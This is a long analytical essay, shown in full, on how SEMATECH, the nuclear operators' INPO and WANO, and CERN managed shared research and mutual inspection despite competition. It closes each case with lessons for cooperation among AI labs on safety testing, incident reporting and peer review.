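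Members also disagreed about what they were paying for. According to Moore, some expected the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines at first and made little progress.

GAO gives another reason for the change. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Those suppliers might have failed as a result, leaving the members dependent on Japanese machines. Both explanations are probably right. The danger to suppliers was a reason to spend more on equipment, and the secrecy meant that members gave up little by spending less on processes. But the companies were also asking Congress for money, so they had good reason to talk to its auditors about suppliers rather than secrecy.

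SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally. By 1991 about 48 percent supported outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers, and the consortium was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) presented the underused plant as a sign of the whole project's troubles.

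### Why equipment was easier to share

A typical chip factory in 1997 used about 40 types of equipment, and some machines cost as much as $7 million each. When a supplier made one of these machines more reliable, every buyer benefited without having to reveal how it set the machine up or combined it with others. In the sharing game, this means each member still benefited from shared research but lost almost nothing by sharing.

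Chip makers had also been duplicating work by each testing the same machines. Moore said SEMATECH came to see that it could do much of this testing once for everybody. It developed common methods for evaluating equipment and a way to estimate a machine's lifetime cost. Common standards meant that suppliers had to customise less for each customer. One member told GAO that the companies would never have adopted such standards acting alone. When members discussed their manufacturing problems, they often found that they had been keeping similar secrets and struggling with the same faults.

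The change did not end the secrecy problem, because suppliers compete with each other too. They worried that rivals would learn about their designs if SEMATECH tested everyone's machines in one building. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' sites and generally let them keep the patents and other intellectual property. Of the 26 supplier executives GAO interviewed, 23 said relations with the chip makers had improved since 1990, when the members adopted guidelines for working more closely with suppliers.

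Free-riding was harder to prevent. At first, suppliers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991, so a supplier that could not sell there had little chance of competing. That year SEMATECH dropped the restriction and kept only the members' right to order and receive new machines first, a lead of six to nine months. Members were then paying to improve machines that their Japanese competitors could also buy.

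Officials often described SEMATECH's work as **precompetitive research**, which companies can do together because it comes before the stage at which they compete. According to *Dram Scam* (1992), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the White House was by then willing to fund commercial technology as long as it was "generic" enough to count as precompetitive.

SEMATECH's experience suggests that members could share research when no member's advantage over the others depended on it, and that how far the research was from a product mattered little. Members refused to share their new manufacturing processes, which may be years away from a product, but they worked together on equipment, which was much closer to the market. About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C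 Research and Development Consortium*. *Competition and Cooperation* (2002), which compares SEMATECH with the Japanese VLSI project, similarly concludes that the way firms competed affected how well they could cooperate.

### Evidence on the results

American chip makers regained the lead by the mid-1990s, but it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed, because the dollar had also fallen, the United States had made a semiconductor trade agreement with Japan, and the market had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. SEMATECH did not achieve its original aim of restoring American leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected American companies to have equipment as good as their Japanese competitors' by then, but still to get fewer good chips from each wafer. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman conclude in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (1994) that the original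 aims proved too hard but that the more modest ones produced significant results. Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production.

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure SEMATECH's effect on its members' own research spending. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms, including 6 of the 14 members, from 1970 to 1993. At member firms this share averaged 10.5 percent before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards, while at the others it rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. But many of the non-members were young companies, which tend to spend heavily on research before they have many sales. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each firm's age, its usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year and conditions in the industry that year.

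After these adjustments, they estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. The member firms in their data had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this comes to roughly $300 million a year.

They tested two explanations for why companies joined SEMATECH. If companies had joined to commit each other to research that benefits the whole industry, their research spending should have risen, by at most the $100 million a year they paid in. If they had joined to avoid duplicating work, it should have fallen. In a simple version of their model, 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the money, so SEMATECH does research worth 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of that research replaces *θ* dollars of a member's own, the member can cut its own research by 28*θ* percent of sales. After paying its dues, it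 saves 28*θ* − 1 percent of sales. A saving of 1.4 percent implies that *θ* is about 0.09, so members would have benefited even though each dollar spent at SEMATECH replaced only nine cents of research at each of them.

Irwin and Klenow therefore saw the fall in spending as a benefit, since companies had acquired the same knowledge more cheaply. They also thought the savings weakened the case for the subsidy, because companies have an incentive to save money together without government help.

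Flamm and Wang disputed both the numbers and this reading. They obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. One estimate, printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been 0.01. That estimate weighted all firms equally, so the effect almost disappeared unless larger firms were given more weight. Twelve of the 71 firms neither made nor designed chips. After adding 46 firms and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still found some signs that members had spent less, but with very wide margins of error.

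They also argued that lower spending did not show why companies had joined. Firms that coordinate their research may spend less if little of it benefits anyone else, but sharing can also lead them to spend more. For example, two companies may each have to finish the same three preliminary projects before starting one of their own. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, projects that neither could have afforded alone may become worthwhile. A subsidy can be justified even when no knowledge reaches competitors, because an inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention.

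The objections are convincing enough that the $300 million saving should not be treated as established. Flamm and Wang thought the best evidence for SEMATECH was that its members kept paying for it after the subsidy ended. This shows that members found it worth the money, but not that they would have started it on their own.

### Departures, the end of the subsidy and foreign members

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had stopped developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. This change had made cooperation possible for most members, but it removed what these three wanted. Moore regretted that almost no new American companies joined, although the industry was growing fast.

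Congress extended SEMATECH's federal funding beyond the planned five years. The funding ended in 1996, after the government and the members had each contributed roughly $850 million. SEMATECH had announced in 1994 that it would stop asking for federal money, which Moore recalled surprised people in Washington. The decision may have been less selfless than it sounded. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an early understanding that the money would stop after ten years, and Ham and colleagues note that Congress had become more sceptical of such programmes. The annual budget then fell from about $180 million to $160 million, but members now paid all of it.

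By then SEMATECH had begun to admit foreign companies. In late 1995 it started a project on larger wafers with six American companies, three European, three South Korean and one Taiwanese. Suppliers were likely to spend more than $10 billion developing the new equipment, about ten times as much as for the previous generation. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size alone and found that it cost more than it was worth. This time the companies agreed on standards in advance. For example, they and their Japanese counterparts would accept only two systems for carrying wafers, down from ten.

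Acting together also created a risk that everyone would make the same mistake. When the industry went into a downturn in 1997, chip makers postponed the change, and the suppliers that had followed the common timetable most closely were left with expensive machines and almost no buyers.

SEMATECH set up an international subsidiary in 1998 and merged into it the following year. Some in Washington worried that foreigners would profit from research that American taxpayers had funded. SEMATECH therefore required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the subsidised years, and did not guarantee them the right to license its patents.

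No Japanese company joined. Ten of them had formed their own consortium, Selete, and the two bodies struggled to share test results. Yet several SEMATECH members had been working with Japanese competitors for years. IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba, and Texas Instruments with Hitachi. Individual companies could choose a Japanese partner and negotiate the terms, but a consortium that had received public money to beat Japan could not easily let Japanese firms in, even after that funding ended.

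### What AI labs could share in the same way

AI labs also need tools that give none of them much of an advantage. They could jointly fund software that runs safety tests, ask chip and server makers for hardware that makes models harder to steal, and agree on a format for reporting incidents, all without explaining how they train their models. But SEMATECH's members kept paying without a subsidy because better machines lowered their costs, whereas a better safety test may delay a lab's next product and mostly benefit people who are not its customers. SEMATECH's members also had a common rival in Japan that was taking business from all of them. The leading American labs compete mainly with each other, though three of them united in 2026 to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

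## INPO and WANO: nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear utilities inspect each other's power stations through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 and still fund. In 1989, operators from around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Each was founded in response to a nuclear accident. Nuclear operators share their mistakes, which is more embarrassing than sharing better machines, as SEMATECH's members did.

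### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Valves of this kind had failed before. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, the operators might have closed the valve and avoided the accident if they had known about the earlier failures.

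The industry had no good way to share such knowledge. Officials told Joseph Rees, who wrote the first in-depth study of INPO, that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later.

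The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists four themes that Rees found in the Kemeny recommendations: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. None of them concerns reactor design, so utilities with different reactors could work on all four together.

The fullest outside description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied it in 2011 as a possible model for oil drillers. INPO then had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. It matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. It also did not lobby, whereas the American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for the oil companies and wrote their safety standards. One industry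 representative told the commission that those standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

### The inspections

At the time of the commission's report, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

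An inspection took five to six weeks. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant and two weeks on site, then wrote its report and reviewed it with INPO's president. On site, the inspectors watched people at work, tested control-room crews in simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection. They judged what they saw against standards that INPO had written with the industry, which often went beyond legal requirements. INPO discouraged checklists because a plant can meet every item on a list and still be badly run. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, federal regulators before 1979 had made much the same mistake by equating obedience to narrow rules with safety.

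The visitors also learn from these inspections, since an engineer who spends two weeks at another company's plant goes home with its methods. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) records that the industry lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.

### Grades, insurance and the regulator

INPO grades each plant after inspecting it, from 1 (the best) to 5. Every year it gathers the utilities' chief executives, and its president reads them every site's grade in a private room. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, in front of all the guests. When the commission reported, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

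The executives seem to take this seriously. One industry official told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." They also have a practical reason to listen to one another, because a company with a good plant may lend staff to one with a bad plant.

The grades are confidential outside that room. Members may not pass inspection reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website for the whole industry, but removes the plant's name. It does not ask members to disclose their costs or plans for selling power. However, INPO encourages plants to show their reports to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and if it finds a defect that a utility must report by law, it has to make sure someone reports it.

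The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. It charges lower premiums to the plants with the best grades. No utility has ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. INPO can also suspend a member, though by 2007 it had never needed to.

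INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from one case. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, without much effect. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

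INPO had known about the problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years, but its private pressure removed the managers only after the government had closed the plant. The oil spill commission treats the case as proof of INPO's power, but it is at least as good evidence that INPO depends on the regulator.

### "Hostages of each other"

Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear utilities came together because unsafe operators within the industry threatened them all. Customers, voters and politicians do not distinguish carefully between one company's reactor and another's, so an accident at the worst plant can ruin the owner of the best. A chief executive who wants to protect the company's investment therefore has to care how other companies run their plants.

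In the sharing game, this is the case where an accident hurts the other player at least as badly as the one who has it, so a player benefits from sharing even if the other shares nothing in return. The utilities had good reason to think they were close to this case, because the reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades.

The Price-Anderson Act also ties the operators together financially, by making the owners of all large reactors share the cost of compensating the public for an accident at any of them. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required cover at about $660 million. But the Act also limits the owners' liability, which weakens their incentive to prevent a catastrophe that could cost far more than the limit.

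The argument explains why utilities wanted each other to be safe, but not why a utility would spend money on its own plant when it could save on maintenance and rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation. It takes grades, an insurer and a regulator to make each utility spend the money. The utilities also depended on each other's safety before 1979 but did very little about it, so they evidently had to see an accident before they believed in the danger.

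Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to keep bad news from the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes criticised INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially. INPO's defenders can point to Peach Bottom. But INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with what later happened at the plants.

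### Chernobyl and the founding of WANO

The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 taught the world's nuclear operators what Three Mile Island had taught American ones, that an accident at one plant could harm them all. No Western utility used that type of reactor, but Western utilities suffered anyway. Italy, for example, gave up nuclear power after a referendum the following year.

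WANO's founders met in Moscow on 15 May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of the 150 organisations running nuclear plants in 31 countries had come to sign the charter. Lord Marshall, who chaired Britain's state electricity generator, told them the utilities should have done this years earlier and it was sad that they had needed accidents to convince them.

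WANO's founders put regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. Each country originally had one ordinary voting member, however many reactors or companies it had. World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety* reports that WANO dropped this rule in 2010 and let every owner or operator join.

WANO based many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Members send in reports of things that went wrong, and WANO analyses the important ones and circulates the lessons. Members also exchange performance figures, visit each other's plants and lend experts. Almost all of this is about running a plant, and very little would help anyone build a weapon or a better reactor. WANO did not share its confidential data with the companies that design and sell reactors, which removed one commercial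 reason for members to withhold information. These choices probably made it easier for Soviet and Western operators to work together.

Participation was patchy for a long time. The encyclopedia article *World Association of Nuclear Operators* dates the first peer review, an inspection by a team from other members' plants, to 1992, at Paks in Hungary. Members did not have to accept reviews until 2006, and it took until 2010 for every plant to be reviewed at least once. Some plants never reported any events. WANO's new chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2013 that there were no longer any of these "silent units". This was progress, though late, because a plant that reports nothing for years is more likely to be hiding problems than to have none.

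### What Fukushima exposed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, was a member of WANO. The association insisted that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted gaps in its work. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* lists these as emergency preparedness, severe accident management, on-site storage of used fuel and, to some extent, design. WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents through good operation and paid little attention to whether a plant could survive a wave higher than its designers expected.

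According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, said that the industry had been overconfident and that safety reviews often assumed an accident at only one reactor on a site.

The accident also drew attention to how little WANO could demand of its members. Before the members voted on reforms that October, WANO listed "greater member accountability to member obligations" among the likely changes. They unanimously approved the reforms, which included sanctions for members that did not comply, according to *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011). Peer reviews would take place every four years instead of six, with a follow-up visit in between, and would cover company headquarters as well as plants. WANO planned to increase its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400. Some in the industry had complained that the four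 regional centres worked to different standards, and WANO's chief executive told the EPRI Journal that the London office was now responsible for checking them.

Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, wanted to go further and publish the reviews. Regaldo refused. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he said. He is probably right. He also declined to publish a recent review of WANO's own offices. As a compromise of sorts, WANO had agreed in 2012 to exchange information with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body.

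Confidentiality does not guarantee honesty either. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012), a talk by the association's managing director, includes the case of a station manager who concealed an event from both the regulator and the company's head office. Peer reviewers can discover concealed events, but they mostly depend on what plant staff show them.

The reforms left some gaps. WANO had hoped to assess how robust plant designs were, but seven years after Fukushima it still did not, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Its reviews are also harder to enforce than INPO's. No international regulator can close a plant for ignoring a review, so where the national regulator is weak, WANO has only persuasion and the threat of sanctions from other members. Its membership has still held together. WANO now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors, and describes its mission as independent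 of geopolitics.

### The American safety record

American plants improved enormously after 1979. INPO gives these figures for a typical plant:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63 percent | Above 91 percent |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' combined radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
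| Industrial accident rate | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The government was also acting during the same period. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who studied unplanned outages after Three Mile Island, point out that the accident led to redesigned control rooms, more training and closer federal inspection. They add that in the late 1980s the NRC's monitoring led to shutdowns of several years at plants it considered unsafe. Some of the improvement came from new equipment, such as replacement steam generators. Even INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams and names the insurer and the industry's research institute alongside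 INPO.

The inspections also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the NRC had both been evaluating the plant regularly. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and sent recommendations to every American plant, all of which carried them out. This response was valuable, but it came only after Davis-Besse had come close to a serious accident.

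INPO very probably helped, because it spread knowledge that utilities had previously kept to themselves. The statistics cannot separate its contribution from the regulator's. They also provide little evidence about the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare for anyone to measure that risk directly.

### Competition between plants

For INPO's first two decades, most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete with each other for customers. State regulators set their prices, generally high enough to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

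Only about half of the reactors changed hands, so Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, hypothetically, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the rest. The national trend would account for 0.3 of the fall at the sold plants, and the sale for the remaining 0.2. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the sales, so Hausman also adjusted for differences in size and technology.

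Hausman found that safety had not worsened and had probably improved. The reactors that were sold had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced more electricity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) links deregulation and the accompanying mergers to a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. Hausman's explanation is that a plant in a competitive market loses a great deal of money whenever it stops, so its owner has a strong reason to maintain it well, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers.

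The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only pre-2008 data or excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. It is safer to conclude only that neither side found that competition had made plants less safe.

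In a summary of her work, Hausman (2014) warns that even this conclusion might not hold without a regulator able to shut unsafe plants, because the fear of a shutdown makes safety profitable. It also might not hold for a plant about to close for good, whose owner has no future profits to protect. A study of other deregulated industries, reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also found no widespread safety lapses in American aviation and railways or British nuclear power, but warned that rapid reorganisation could be dangerous.

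These studies measured safety rather than information sharing, for which the main evidence is INPO's own account that its members reaffirmed the need to exchange operating information after deregulation. No company left, and members kept lending people (600 in 2006). But leaving would have endangered a company's insurance, so continued membership does not prove that members were as candid as before. Still, they had little to lose by being candid, because a plant that learns how to avoid a shutdown barely affects the price another plant gets for its power. Like SEMATECH's members, the utilities could share knowledge on which nobody's competitive advantage depended.

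New companies are a harder test for INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Many of these start-ups are years from running a plant and may join later, but they did not live through Three Mile Island, and some see INPO as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. That trust is a risky reason to cut inspections if INPO's authority depends on the regulator as much as Peach Bottom suggests.

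### The differences from AI labs

AI labs could copy INPO's visiting teams and confidential grades, but they lack many of the conditions that made these work. Most US utilities did not compete for the same customers when they founded INPO, whereas a lab that let a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models would be showing a competitor its next product. The utilities had also just seen a serious accident damage the whole industry, while AI companies have so far only warned of one. The NRC could close a plant, but no US agency has comparable legal power over a frontier model. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI avoid the problem of competition because they come from outside organisations, but a lab could end the arrangement without the risk of losing insurance that a utility would face if it left INPO.

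## CERN: a shared laboratory kept apart from weapons and profit

SEMATECH's and INPO's members shared knowledge but kept their own factories and power stations. In 1954 twelve European states went further and founded a jointly owned laboratory near Geneva, the European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN). It studies the particles that make up matter, and proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after it. Its founders included Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, which had been at war with each other less than ten years earlier.

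### The price of an accelerator

The founders wanted a particle accelerator, a machine that speeds up particles such as protons and fires them at a target. Physicists study the collisions to learn what atomic nuclei consist of. Higher-energy collisions reveal more but require larger and more expensive machines.

In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski (1961), one of the physicists who planned the laboratory, dates the need for new equipment to 1947, when an accelerator in California began to produce discoveries. By about 1950 no European country had shown any willingness to pay for a comparable machine. Governments would spend money on anything atomic, but atomic energy also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". High-energy physics was close enough to atomic energy to share its prestige but far enough from uranium fission to avoid its secrecy.

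The first public proposal came in December 1949, at a European cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie, who wanted an international laboratory with more money than any national one. De Broglie thought countries would cooperate more easily in science than in economics or politics, because material and national interests mattered less in science.

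### Rabi's proposal and the American motives

In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea at a Florence conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. With the State Department's approval, he won a resolution supporting regional laboratories for research that no single country could afford. He had helped found Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities shared, and he wanted European governments to share a laboratory in the same way.

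Brookhaven was getting a nuclear reactor as well as an accelerator, and that spring a group of French physicists had proposed a European laboratory with both. Rabi would support only the accelerator. Krige quotes Rabi's later explanation in *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*: nuclear energy smelled of the military and of commerce, and "it would have been full of rivalry". Rabi also expected each government to put its own atomic relationship with Washington first, as Britain had been doing since 1946.

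The United States had its own reasons to help. John Krige, one of CERN's historians, described them in Physics Today (2004):

- Washington wanted West Germany to recover as a barrier to communism, but inside European institutions that would limit its freedom to rearm. The occupation laws kept German scientists away from reactors, so they could join a laboratory only if it had none.
- The Americans had developed radar, the atomic bomb and penicillin from discoveries made abroad, and they expected to profit from European basic research again.
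- President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. Europeans could carry on with the unclassified research.
- American scientists could discreetly judge the abilities of foreign colleagues, including Soviet ones, by talking physics with them.

The last two motives were partly military. American officials could support a laboratory that did no weapons work because it would help them in other ways, including with their own weapons programme.

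How much credit Rabi deserves is disputed. Schopper (2005), a former head of CERN, argued in *Cern’s Early History Revisited* that Rabi essentially summarised earlier European efforts. Krige (2005) replied in *CERN’s Early History Revisited* that the laboratory had many founders but that Rabi had a foreign policy agenda. Both can be right, because the Europeans already had the idea but did not know, four years after the McMahon Act, whether Washington would try to stop them, and Rabi's speech reassured them.

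### Planning and the choice of Geneva

Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, chose physicists as personal consultants to plan the laboratory instead of asking governments to send representatives. The physicists proposed one accelerator as powerful as any in the world and a smaller one that would be ready sooner. When the governments met in December 1951, they had a detailed plan to consider. UNESCO had invited all its European members, but none from eastern Europe replied.

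The consultants also suggested starting with a provisional body to draw up designs and a budget. It would cost only $200,000 to $250,000, and its members could use all the designs themselves, so a government risked little by joining. Eleven governments signed up in February 1952. Britain, the only European country that could have hoped to build such a machine alone, contributed money but officially remained an observer until the permanent convention.

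Copenhagen, Arnhem, Geneva and Longjumeau, near Paris, offered sites. Some experts wanted to build on an existing centre, particularly Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The council chose Geneva in October 1952 but left the theoretical work with Bohr for the first few years. According to a CERN statement of founding principles, a small neutral country was chosen because in one of the countries that had fought the war, "sooner or later the spirit of national interest would have prevailed".

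The Swiss government had to reconcile hosting the laboratory with the country's neutrality. Strasser (2009), in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*, explains that the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, divided international bodies into political ones, which Switzerland avoided, and "technical" ones, which it could join. A nuclear laboratory could pass as technical only if it had no military ties, so Switzerland had its own reason to want military work banned. Some people in Geneva opposed the laboratory and its supporters had to campaign for it, but more than 70 percent of voters approved it in a referendum.

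### The rule on military work and publication

The governments signed the convention on 1 July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The original text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960). Its second article contains CERN's best-known rule: "The Organization shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available".

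The two requirements support each other. A laboratory that publishes its results is a poor place to develop a secret weapon, and openness lets each member see that the others are not trying to develop one. Publication also prevents any member's companies from keeping a discovery to themselves.

The rule on military work and publication applies only to what CERN itself does. A member's weapons designers can read CERN's papers, and members may withhold any information if they consider that sharing it would harm their security. Britain could therefore join CERN while it was still trying to regain access to American nuclear secrets. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) shows that the members left the rule unchanged when they revised the convention in 1971.

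### Contributions and votes

Members pay in proportion to their average net national income over the latest three years with available figures, and the council revises the scale every three years. Under the original convention, no state had to pay more than 25 percent of the cost of the basic programme. Since 1971 the council has been able to set the maximum itself.

In early 1953 the planners estimated that the first seven years would cost 130 million Swiss francs, or about $30 million. The table applies the opening scale to that estimate, although the scale was fixed only until the end of 1956.

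| Member | Opening share | Cost over seven years, in Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23.84 percent | 31.0 million |
| France | 23.84 percent | 31.0 million |
| West Germany | 17.70 percent | 23.0 million |
| Italy | 10.20 percent | 13.3 million |
| Switzerland | 3.71 percent | 4.8 million |
| Greece | 0.97 percent | 1.3 million |

Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Yugoslavia paid the rest. Even the largest contributors could use the machines for less than a quarter of their price.

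Each member has one vote, whatever it pays. Britain and France together provided nearly half the money but had only two votes out of twelve. The council needs a two-thirds majority of all members for the most important decisions, such as appointing the director or changing the scale of contributions.

Anyone can read CERN's results for free, so the founders could prevent free-riding only by controlling access to the machines and the council. Only states that pay for an additional programme can take part in it. A state that falls about two years behind with its contributions normally loses its vote. States that joined after 1954 had to pay towards machines that the others had already bought, so they gained nothing by waiting. No member could give notice to leave during the first seven years.

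The convention also protected governments against paying alone. It took effect only when at least seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it and together accounted for at least 75 percent of contributions. If either Britain or France had stayed out, every other state except Greece would have had to ratify. As with the simultaneous exchange in the sharing game, no state was committed until enough others were.

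### Distrust of German scientists

CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, but national feeling still affected who got the jobs. Krige draws here on research by Armin Hermann, another historian of CERN. Countries that paid a large share expected some senior posts, yet none of the first division leaders was German. CERN officials told the physicist Werner Heisenberg that the German candidates had not been good enough, but he did not believe them. Felix Bloch, the first director general, said privately that he could hardly support a German as head of administration and finance unless he was entirely sure of the man's political past.

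The founders therefore cooperated without fully trusting each other. They admitted West Germany and took its money, but kept its scientists out of the top posts for the time being. This was unfair to any German candidate with a clean record, though it probably made West German membership easier for the other founders to accept.

CERN also had to keep its poorest members interested. According to Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of science, some members could not assemble even one university group in nuclear physics. From the early 1960s CERN trained their scientists and lent them instruments. Without this help, Greece and Yugoslavia would have been paying for machines that mainly scientists from other countries could use.

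### How much the choice of subject mattered

Krige, Hermann, Dominique Pestre and Ulrike Mersits wrote the standard history of CERN's founding, but Krige and Pestre emphasise different causes in their own work. Krige stresses American policy and the decision to leave out the reactor. Pestre (1984), in *The European organisation for nuclear research (CENR)*, credits physicists and science administrators who cared more about Europe than about their governments' differences, and the fact that no country could afford the project alone. Kowarski, who was there, thought it helped to have one huge, clearly defined machine as the goal, to involve scientists at every stage and to begin cheaply.

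CERN provided something close to a test of these explanations in 1958, when its managers proposed a joint study of controlled fusion with Euratom, the new atomic energy body of six western European states. Fusion powers the hydrogen bomb, and physicists hoped to use it to generate electricity. CERN had the same members, rules and leading scientists as before, but the subject now had military and commercial value.

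Britain was ahead of the rest of Europe in fusion and wanted to stay ahead. It was also about to sign its 1958 nuclear agreement with the United States. British delegates got the plan reduced to a study group that could not do research, and Euratom could only send observers. The following year CERN's managers advised against entering a field of commercial and strategic importance. Britain then built a national fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford.

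The comparison is imperfect because CERN also wanted to save its money for new accelerators, and nobody yet knew which kind of fusion machine to build. Still, it supports Rabi's judgement that governments would not pool their work on a subject in which they hoped to beat each other. A harmless subject was probably necessary for CERN because it removed governments' main reason not to cooperate. But it was not enough by itself, since plenty of harmless subjects have no shared laboratory. The high cost of accelerators also gave governments a reason to cooperate.

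### Exchanges with Dubna and Serpukhov

The Soviet Union and ten other communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in March 1956, according to JINR's *History*. This shared laboratory, at Dubna near Moscow, competed directly with CERN, and its accelerator of the smaller type was slightly more powerful than CERN's.

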